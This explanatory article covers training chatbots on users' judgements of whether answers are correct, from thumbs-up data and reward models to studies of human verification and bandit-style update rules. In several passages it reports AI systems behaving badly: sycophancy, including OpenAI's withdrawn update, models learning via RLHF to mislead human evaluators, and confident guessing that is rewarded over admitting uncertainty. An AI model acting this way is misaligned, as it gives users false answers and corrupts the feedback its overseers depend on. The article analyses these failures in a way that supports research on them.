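# Training language models on users' judgements of whether their answers are correct

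## What a user's verdict is and how it can become a training signal

A large language model is a program that generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Most chatbots built on these models let users react to an answer with a thumbs-up, a rating, or a reply such as "no, that's wrong". A verdict is a reaction that expresses a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Pressing a button gives explicit feedback, while a verdict that the developer infers from a thank-you or a repeated question is implicit feedback. Developers can record verdicts and train the model to produce more answers like the ones users approved. However, users approve answers they believe are correct (perceived correctness), and they seldom have a reliable way to check whether those answers are in fact correct (true correctness).

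### From a click to a changed model

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. A DeepSeek model gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three answers were fluent and specific, but none had the right title or year.

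Suppose a librarian asks ChatGPT this question while filling in a catalogue record. The title sounds like a computer science dissertation and nothing on the screen contradicts it, so she presses thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may now use the entire conversation for training, even if she has opted out of training in her settings. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for the business versions of its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic does not train on those chats by default, but it may train on the ones that users report through the thumbs buttons.

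How developers can use the click depends on how they build a chatbot. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (billions of numbers) until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. The second stage, post-training, teaches it to give good responses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists three common methods for this stage. The first is to fine-tune the model on questions paired with ideal answers, which it learns to imitate. The other two are forms of reinforcement learning, one with a second model as the grader and one with a function that already holds the true answer.

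Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write the ideal answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates its weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward, so if a wrong answer is rated highly, the update makes it more likely, just as it would a right one.

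A training run produces far more responses than people could rate by hand. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, a model that learns from a stock of human judgements to predict what the judgement of a new response would be, and use its score as the reward. (Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of these methods, uses the term more widely, for anything that evaluates an output, fixed rules included.)

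Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a reward model built from users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and about one response in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues collected a million conversations, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10 percent, and labelled each final response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They trained a small version of Llama 3 to estimate the probability of a heart. A larger Llama 3 then wrote four responses to each prompt, and the team trained it on the one that scored best. Hearts supplied one of three objectives. The other two, helpfulness and safety, were scored by reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. A heart is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a click on a "correct" button would be, and the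 lack of a heart is even weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, since a user may think an answer is good and leave it unmarked.

The librarian's thumbs-up could affect the chatbot in the same way. One label among a million would barely change the reward model. But if many users approve answers that confidently name a title, a university and a year, and few of them look the title up, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. When the chatbot is then trained on the dissertation question, its confident wrong titles may score higher than "I don't know", and each update would make them more likely. The next person to ask would be more likely to get the title that the librarian approved, and people who ask about other obscure dissertations would be more likely to get an equally specific answer.

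### Correctness, verdict and reward

The librarian's case involves three quantities, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate symbol for each. R* is what the developer really wants, which here is correctness. R-human is the rating a person gives, usually under time pressure. For a chatbot's user, this rating is the verdict. R-train is the reward that training maximises, usually an automatic imitation of R-human.

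Their programming experiment shows how the three can differ for a single answer. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average), which are small checks that run the code on a given input and compare the result. The human evaluators, students with experience of Python, had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot study they typically wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate them, the researchers set the training reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest official tests. That reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness had a lower correlation with their judgements, at 0.49. Because the reward imitated the evaluators well, it also repeated their mistake of accepting programs that handle the easy inputs but fail on the hard ones.

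A reward model trained on users' verdicts can also lose information about correctness. When Han and colleagues read the responses that had received hearts, they found encouraging messages, friendly farewells and factual answers "perceived as correct". But the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and the team judged it useful only for tone and style. It had also learned an incidental link between hearts and goodbyes. Responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get a heart, presumably because contented users react as they leave. After the strongest training on this reward, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished.

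Correctness, the user's verdict and the reward can agree on most ordinary answers but diverge during training. Training moves the model towards the answers that score highest, and these may be the ones that are scored wrongly.

### The true and false approval rates

Two numbers describe how well verdicts measure correctness. The true approval rate, t, is the probability that users judge an answer correct when it is correct. The false approval rate, f, is the probability that they judge it correct when it is wrong. The table sorts 100 hypothetical answers by whether they are correct and whether users judge them correct.

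| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User judges it correct | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| User judges it incorrect | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Here t is 63 out of 70, or 0.9, and f is 18 out of 30, or 0.6. The developer sees only the right-hand column, which shows 81 approvals and 19 rejections. More than a fifth of the approved answers are wrong, and the developer can't tell from the log which ones.

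If training raises approvals from 81 to 84, the model may have learned to answer ten more questions correctly. With 80 correct answers, 20 wrong ones, and the same t and f, users approve 72 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, for a total of 84. Or the model may have learned nothing about the questions and only become more persuasive when wrong, raising f from 0.6 to 0.7. Users then approve 63 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, which also totals 84. Accuracy is 80 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second, but counting approvals cannot distinguish the two cases. The value of approvals as a training signal therefore depends largely on how far t exceeds f and whether that gap survives training.

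### Users compared with other judges

Users are in a weak position to judge facts. Chatterji and colleagues classed 49 percent of messages to ChatGPT as "Asking", meaning that they sought information or advice, and people who ask for a fact mostly do so because they don't know it. They normally see a single answer and have nothing to compare it with, although ChatGPT occasionally shows two and asks them to choose. Nobody trains them or pays them to judge carefully. Cai and Li (2025) write in *Users as Annotators* that users are "neither incentivized nor obligated" to judge consistently. The usual way to guard against careless labelling is to slip in test questions with known answers, but that isn't possible here because users choose their own questions.

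Cai and Li also call users the best experts on responses to their own prompts. That is plausible when users judge whether a response meets their needs, but less so when they judge whether a stated fact is true, and verdicts mix the two. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model sort complaints from real conversations by whether they would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9 percent would. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan has revealed a preference, not an error in the recipe. Praise can also reflect something other than correctness. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended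 to praise a model for going along with an improper request.

Paid annotators work from written guidelines, often compare two responses side by side, and can lose the work if they are careless. They cost money and may know little about the subject of a user's question. Expert checkers come closest to true correctness. For the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer, whereas the evaluators in the experiment had three minutes. Such checking is too expensive for large-scale training. Automatic checks, such as unit tests or comparison with a stored answer, cost little and are unaffected by a confident tone, but they are available only where someone has already written the test or the answer. For the dissertation title, the stored answer would be the library record, which the librarian was still trying to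 write.

### Why developers want verdicts anyway

The first attraction of users' verdicts is their quantity. Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. If one response in a thousand drew a reaction, the rate Meta saw for heart reactions, that would produce about 18 million labels a week without paying annotators. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotated data grow with labelling budgets and not with actual use. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, call it a missed opportunity that developers typically discard what they could learn from conversations.

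Users' verdicts also cover the questions that people really ask. Jin and colleagues measured how much requests differ in meaning and scored real ChatGPT conversations at 0.865, well above one widely used annotated collection (0.751) but only slightly above another (0.848).

A stronger argument is that users sometimes know things that no automated judge has access to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The smaller model repaired 77.9 percent with the complaint and 42.7 percent without it; the larger one repaired 95.6 and 86.3 percent. Where the larger model removed the error only when given the complaint, a stronger AI judge still failed to prefer the repaired answer 45.4 percent of the time. The experiment avoids the librarian's problem, because the model that planted each error also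 wrote the complaint about it, so the results show how useful a correct verdict is. Using real conversations, Liu and colleagues found that simply training a model towards responses that users praised and away from those they criticised can make it worse.

### Accuracy and expressed uncertainty

The librarian's chatbot could have *hedged*, which means signalling uncertainty about a claim ("I think he finished it in 2001, but I am not sure"), or *abstained*, which means declining to answer ("I don't know the title of that dissertation"). *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right across a set of answers. A well-calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a chatbot correctly says 2001, the user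 objects, and the chatbot replies, "You're right, it was 2002." In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was sycophantic. The company thinks a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed to the sycophancy.

Training on verdicts therefore raises the questions of whether the share of correct answers rises along with the share of approved ones, and how the model's expressions of uncertainty change. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank. A "correct" button may create the same incentive, because a user who receives "I don't know" has no answer to mark as correct, even when that was the most accurate response the model could have given.

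## How well users can tell a correct answer from a wrong one

Researchers measure how accurately users judge answers by showing people answers already known to be right or wrong and comparing people's judgements with the known results. People usually do better than chance, but often only slightly, and they approve many wrong answers.

### Confidence compared with correctness

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each person saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. A small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

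The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it picked, relative to the other options. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

They then used two scores to compare both kinds of confidence with whether the answers were correct. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If people are 90 percent confident in a group of answers and only 60 percent are right, the error for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

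| | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, explanations matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
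| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. It was small for the trivia questions but large for the multiple-choice questions, mainly because people trusted the answers too much. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can tell correct answers from wrong ones, and it was large in every case. With the default explanations, people did only slightly better than chance, although the models' internal confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well.

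How well users can tell correct answers from wrong ones limits how informative a "correct" button can be. Suppose they press it whenever their confidence passes some threshold, approving a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. These yes-or-no verdicts have a discrimination score of (1 + t − f) / 2, if ties count as half. Reducing a fine-grained confidence estimate to yes or no normally loses information, so if the estimates score 0.59, t can exceed f by at most about 0.18. Users who approve 90 percent of the correct answers would then also approve at least 72 percent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, an approval at those rates raises the chance that an answer is correct to only about 74 percent.

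The task was harder than everyday use in some ways. The team chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o was right on 63 percent of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample. They also told participants not to look up the trivia answers. But most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice topics, and many people who ask a chatbot for a fact also lack specialist knowledge of the subject. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, they chose the model's option 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

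A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses, of about nine words, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest responses. Length therefore raises t and f together, so a developer sees more approvals without learning more about which answers are correct.

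People show the same preference when they ask their own questions. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where users asked two anonymous models with web access a question and voted for the better response. In more than 12,000 votes, longer responses tended to win. The association between length and winning was less than half as strong for simple factual questions, where a long response may be a nuisance.

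Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether people judge better when the wording reflects the model's internal confidence. They collected ratings of explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in an answer when the explanation sounded surer. They then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65 percent, "somewhat sure" up to 75 percent and "sure" above that. Both gaps narrowed, as the last column of the table shows.

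This was a simulation on existing ratings, with thresholds chosen to give good scores on the same data. The improvement didn't depend entirely on that choice, since averaging over all the thresholds tried for GPT-3.5 still gave a discrimination of 0.649, up from 0.589. But although people had learned when to doubt the model, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Verdicts collected under these conditions would partly repeat the model's own estimate of its accuracy and give the developer less new information than the higher scores suggest.

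### Experts checking answers in their own field

People who work in a field have more knowledge to check an answer against, but they can still miss errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested ChatGPT on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 52 percent of its answers contained incorrect information. That error rate is out of date, but the way people judged the answers is still informative. Twelve programmers compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and they could search the web and run the code. They overlooked the errors in 39 percent of the incorrect ChatGPT answers. Seven of them said the logical, thorough explanations had persuaded them.

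Experts missed a larger share of errors in a more recent study, *EduPanel* (2026). They checked the output of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of it. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. If everything they didn't reject counts as approved, t (the share of correct outputs approved) was 0.90 and f (the share of wrong outputs approved) was 0.56.

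The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They changed 21 percent of their own ratings where the system's output contained a planted error, and 17 percent where it was correct. A developer who inferred the experts' judgements from those changes would have seen almost no difference between correct and wrong outputs, even though the experts' stated disagreement differed clearly between the two.

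Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 with links to medical sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, the physician switched to the correct answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases, or about a third.

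These error rates can't be ranked because they come from different tasks and use different definitions of approval, but they suggest that professional users approve a substantial share of wrong answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't lower f, which depends only on how people judge wrong answers.

### What makes a verdict more accurate

Expertise does not consistently help users tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic. For GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.600 among those who rated themselves above 50 percent and 0.579 among the rest, but the difference was not reliable. Six of the programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues blamed missed errors on a lack of expertise, but the study found no significant relation between expertise in a topic and overlooked errors. With only twelve participants,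 it could have missed a moderate relation.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.35) between self-reported expertise and accuracy, but its participants were judging whether news articles were machine-written and whether they were legitimate. General experience may matter less than knowing the answer to the particular question, and people who ask for a fact usually don't know it.

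Time and attention probably matter too, though the evidence is indirect. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 software developers in Bangladesh who use AI to write code. Those who read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. But developers also said that checking took up much of the time the AI had saved, which gives them a reason to skip it. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row. Their 1,054 participants averaged only about two judgements each, so that finding must rest on a small group. The finding is more relevant to paid annotators, who rate answers for hours, than to users who occasionally rate one.

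With a source or a test, users can check an answer instead of judging whether it seems plausible. All twelve programmers in the Stack Overflow study ran code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors when checking would have meant setting up a program to run or reading long documentation. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people don't always check answers even when they can. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer on the page. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could visit any other website, and a browser extension recorded the addresses.

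Slight differences in checking habits don't explain why people still accepted wrong answers. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, depending mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots. Those who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Searching may still help, since participants chose when to search and may have done so on the questions they found hardest. Even so, the result shows that a developer can't treat a verdict as reliable just because the user had a search engine available.

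Some errors become visible only after the user has given a verdict. Kabir and colleagues describe a ChatGPT program that kept reducing a number inside a loop until it tried to divide by zero. A programmer who read only the first few lines, or stopped the test early, could easily have approved it. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 99.1 percent of developers said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure counts every developer who had ever done so, so it isn't an estimate of f. But if those developers had pressed a "correct" button when they accepted the code, the log would contain approvals of programs they later found to be faulty.

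### Citations as a reason to approve

Citations should help users by letting them check claims, but they also make an answer look better supported, even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in an experiment with 303 people. Participants typed in their own questions, received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations that were search results for the answer, while others saw links taken from earlier participants' questions.

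Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones but, according to the researchers, still more than those with none. The researchers added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answers, so the citations can't have made the answers more accurate. Participants could check a citation by holding the mouse over it to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10 percent. When they checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may not have caused the lower rating, because people who check may already be suspicious.

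Votes collected by Miroyan and colleagues provide similar evidence. In about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to classify whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then estimated how the number of citations of each kind was related to winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, which means that an advantage of one unit on the study's normalised scale was associated with odds of winning about 1.34 and 1.31 times as high, respectively. Contradicting citations had no clear association with winning. These are correlations, and responses with more citations may have been better in other ways, but users evidently did little to penalise irrelevant citations.

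A source that seems to support an answer can mislead even careful readers, but in the study by Chanda and colleagues such support was a useful clue overall. Their physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer, separately from whether they believed the answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the system was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise.

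The same clue did harm when the system was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no source supporting the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source did support it. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to think the source supported the wrong answer. Still, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer could raise f among users careful enough to read it.

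### The wording of the question and the choice of answers

A user's response also depends on what the developer asks. If the question is "Was this helpful?" rather than "Was this correct?", users have to decide for themselves which qualities of the answer to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Averaging their ratings then combines judgements of different qualities.

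The programmers rated the same Stack Overflow answers differently depending on which quality they were asked to judge. For correctness, they gave human answers an average of 4.41 and ChatGPT's 3.21, a difference of 1.20. The difference was only 0.79 for usefulness, and ChatGPT's answers were level with the human ones on comprehensiveness. When the programmers chose the answer they preferred, they picked ChatGPT's 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they picked were incorrect. Asking about correctness avoids directly rewarding some of the other qualities, though it doesn't make people good at judging correctness.

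Most feedback buttons also have no option for a user who can't tell. Survey researchers have long known that people give opinions they don't hold, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite findings that adding "I don't know" to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers. Miroyan and colleagues let users declare a tie, and ties made up 31 percent of votes in one comparison on Search Arena and 45 percent in another on Text Arena, a companion platform for general chat. A tie can mean that both responses were equally good, so these figures don't directly measure uncertainty, but without that option many of those users would have had to choose one response.

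An "unsure" option could give the developer fewer verdicts but make each one better evidence of correctness. Suppose 40 percent of users can't tell whether an answer is right, and approve 80 percent of answers regardless. The other 60 percent approve 95 percent of correct answers and 35 percent of wrong ones. If everyone must choose, the share of correct answers approved (t) is 0.89 and the share of wrong answers approved (f) is 0.53, a difference of 0.36. If the first group presses "unsure" and the developer leaves those responses out, t is 0.95 and f is 0.35, a difference of 0.60. The benefit depends on users recognising their own uncertainty, and the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured suggests that many misled users would still press "correct".

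Showing two answers side by side makes judging easier in one respect, because the user can see where they differ. Four of the twelve programmers said they had spotted errors by comparing the two answers and asking which made more sense. But the better answer may still be wrong. People's choices also don't always match their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose one option and then gave the rejected one a higher score. In a small sample of votes, excluding ties, Search Arena users agreed with expert annotators 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting. Many of the questions had no single correct answer, so some of the disagreement was about taste.

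A second answer would mainly have warned the librarian with the dissertation record that something was wrong. If she had seen ChatGPT's title next to DeepSeek's, she would have known that at least one was wrong and might have looked for the library record. Both titles were wrong, so she would have had to approve a wrong one if the screen had only let her choose between them.

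## Updating a model from explicit yes-or-no verdicts

A user who presses "wrong" judges only the answer the model gave. If the librarian had rejected ChatGPT's title for the dissertation, the developer would have learned that the title was wrong, but not what it should have been. In supervised training, every question comes with its correct answer, so an update can raise that answer's probability regardless of what the model would have said.

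### The contextual bandit problem

Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler who pulls one lever never finds out what the other levers would have paid. Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022), in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, give the standard definition. At each step the learner receives a context x, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It chooses an action y according to its policy π and observes a reward r for that action alone. For a chatbot, x is the question, y is the answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The developer assigns a value of r to each verdict, such as 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

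The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the total reward the best possible policy would have collected minus the total the learner collected. Keeping regret low requires a compromise, because a model that always gives the answer it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, but trying alternatives means showing users many wrong answers.

### One update, step by step

The developer wants to raise the expected reward for a question. This is the reward of each possible answer, weighted by the probability that the model gives it:

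J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y.

To raise J, the developer changes the model's parameters θ (its weights) along the gradient, the direction in which J increases fastest. Computing that gradient directly would require the reward of every possible answer. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

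This is an average over answers that the model itself would give, and a single sampled answer provides an unbiased estimate of it. The update then has three steps:

1. Sample an answer y from π(y|x) and show it to the user.
2. Convert the user's verdict into a reward r.
3. Change the parameters: θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π(y|x), where η is a small step size.

A positive reward makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing. A developer who scores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 therefore trains the model only on approvals. The reward applies to the whole answer, so if an answer names the right university but the wrong year, a negative reward makes both less likely.

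Suppose a user asks for the year of Kalai's dissertation, and the model has only three possible answers: 2002 (probability 50 percent), 2001 (30 percent, and correct) and 2005 (20 percent). The model's parameters are one score per answer, and it converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The gradient of log π for the sampled answer is then 1 minus that answer's probability with respect to its own score, and the negative of each other answer's probability with respect to that answer's score. If the user wrongly approves 2002 and the step size is 1, the score for 2002 rises by 0.5, while the scores for 2001 and 2005 fall by 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the probabilities after this verdict and after each of three others.

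| | 2002 (wrong) | 2001 (correct) | 2005 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| After "yes" to 2002 | 68.1% | 18.4% | 13.5% |
| After "yes" to 2001 | 28.3% | 56.4% | 15.3% |
| After "no" to 2002 | 31.8% | 42.5% | 25.6% |
| After "no" to 2005 | 62.5% | 30.7% | 6.8% |

Real updates are much smaller. They also affect other questions, because a language model uses the same weights for all of them.

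### What a "no" can and cannot teach

A "no" to 2002 makes 2001 the most likely answer, although the user never mentioned 2001. It gains more than 2005 only because the model already gave it a higher probability. If 2005 had been the second most likely answer, the same "no" would have raised its probability most. More generally, *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a single update of the kind in the table always lowers the probability of the rejected answer and never spreads the remaining probability more evenly among the other answers.

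Rejecting an unlikely answer can raise the probability of the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the last row of the table, 2005 loses 13.2 points, and 12.5 of them go to 2002. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes the same shift towards the top candidate and proposes a training method that applies a stronger penalty only when the rejected word was the model's first choice.

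How much a model learns from a "no" depends on its existing knowledge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that penalising incorrect solutions, without rewarding correct ones, was enough to improve models' reasoning, because probability shifted to alternatives that the model already rated as plausible. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), a model fine-tuned only on wrong answers to exam questions learned to distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Both experiments used reliable labels on problems where the model had some idea of the solution. When a model invents the title of an obscure dissertation, a "no" rules out only that title among countless possible inventions.

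An accurate "yes" is much more useful than an accurate "no". If a question has only one correct answer, a "yes" identifies it, and the developer can use the question and answer as a supervised example. But the model has to produce the correct answer before anyone can approve it.

### Several verdicts on the same question

In *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020) collected verdicts on many answers to the same question. Their system was extractive, meaning it answered by selecting a span of words from a given passage. They trained it on 10 percent of a dataset's labelled dialogues and then had it answer questions from the other 90 percent. A program, not users, gave the verdicts, marking an answer "correct" only when its span exactly matched the stored one.

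Feedback-weighted learning begins with an ideal distribution, in which a correct answer has a weight of e^β and a wrong one e^(−β). The number β controls how strongly the verdict counts. Training moves the model's own distribution towards this ideal. Nobody knows in advance which answers are correct, so the system samples several, obtains a verdict on each, and gives each one an importance weight:

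ω = e^β / q(y|x) if the answer was correct, and e^(−β) / q(y|x) if it was wrong.

Here q(y|x) is the probability that the system sampled that answer. The researchers sampled from a mixture of 97 percent the model's own distribution and 3 percent a uniform one, so that every answer had some chance of appearing. The system divides each weight by the sum of the weights, then raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its normalized weight.

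Dividing by q(y|x) compensates for the fact that the model samples some answers more often than others. With β set to 1, a wrong answer sampled with probability 0.6 has a weight of about 0.6, and a correct answer sampled with probability 0.2 has a weight of about 13.6. The correct answer therefore receives 96 percent of the update. Campos and colleagues used a β of 76, which gives the correct answer practically all of it. However, if every sampled answer is wrong, the e^(−β) terms cancel, and the update makes those wrong answers more likely, giving the most weight to the least likely ones.

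The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. QuAC contains conversations about people with Wikipedia pages, and DoQA contains conversations based on online forums. The starting system for both datasets was trained only on QuAC.

| | Starting system | After training on verdicts | After training on the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
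| QuAC | 49.0 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| DoQA, cooking | 39.8 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| DoQA, movies | 40.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| DoQA, travel | 35.6 | 47.2 | 47.1 |

Training on verdicts achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training on true answers on QuAC, and nearly all of it on DoQA. But the system sampled 50 answers per question in each of three passes through the data. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that with real users, this would require different people to ask the same question, and that they assumed every verdict was accurate.

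### One simulated verdict per question

Gao, Choi and Artzi allowed only one verdict per question. They also worked with an extractive system and simulated the users, giving a reward of 1 if the answer matched the stored span exactly and −0.1 if it did not. They used the basic update above, except that the system always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one. On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this gave a final F1 of 80.0, compared with 73.6 for sampling. Exploration hurt performance because almost any randomly chosen span is wrong.

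The researchers trained starting models on 64, 256 or 1,024 labelled examples and then updated them on simulated verdicts. The table shows F1 before and after for the weakest and strongest starting models, and for a model trained on every label.

| Dataset | Start: 64 examples | Start: 1,024 examples | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 → 81.6 | 78.0 → 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 → 67.5 | 66.2 → 70.5 | 80.0 |
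| Natural Questions | 21.8 → 61.8 | 61.8 → 67.9 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 → 1.1 | 55.1 → 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 → 17.5 | 34.2 → 62.1 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 → 3.1 | 65.0 → 70.3 | 83.8 |

A weak model could improve greatly or collapse. The researchers suspect that the quality of the stored answers affected the outcome, since TriviaQA and SearchQA matched questions to web passages automatically, and people did relatively poorly on NewsQA. When a stored answer is faulty, the simulated user who relies on it gives a faulty verdict. Chance also affected the results. When the team repeated the HotpotQA experiment with five different sets of 64 examples, four runs succeeded and one failed.

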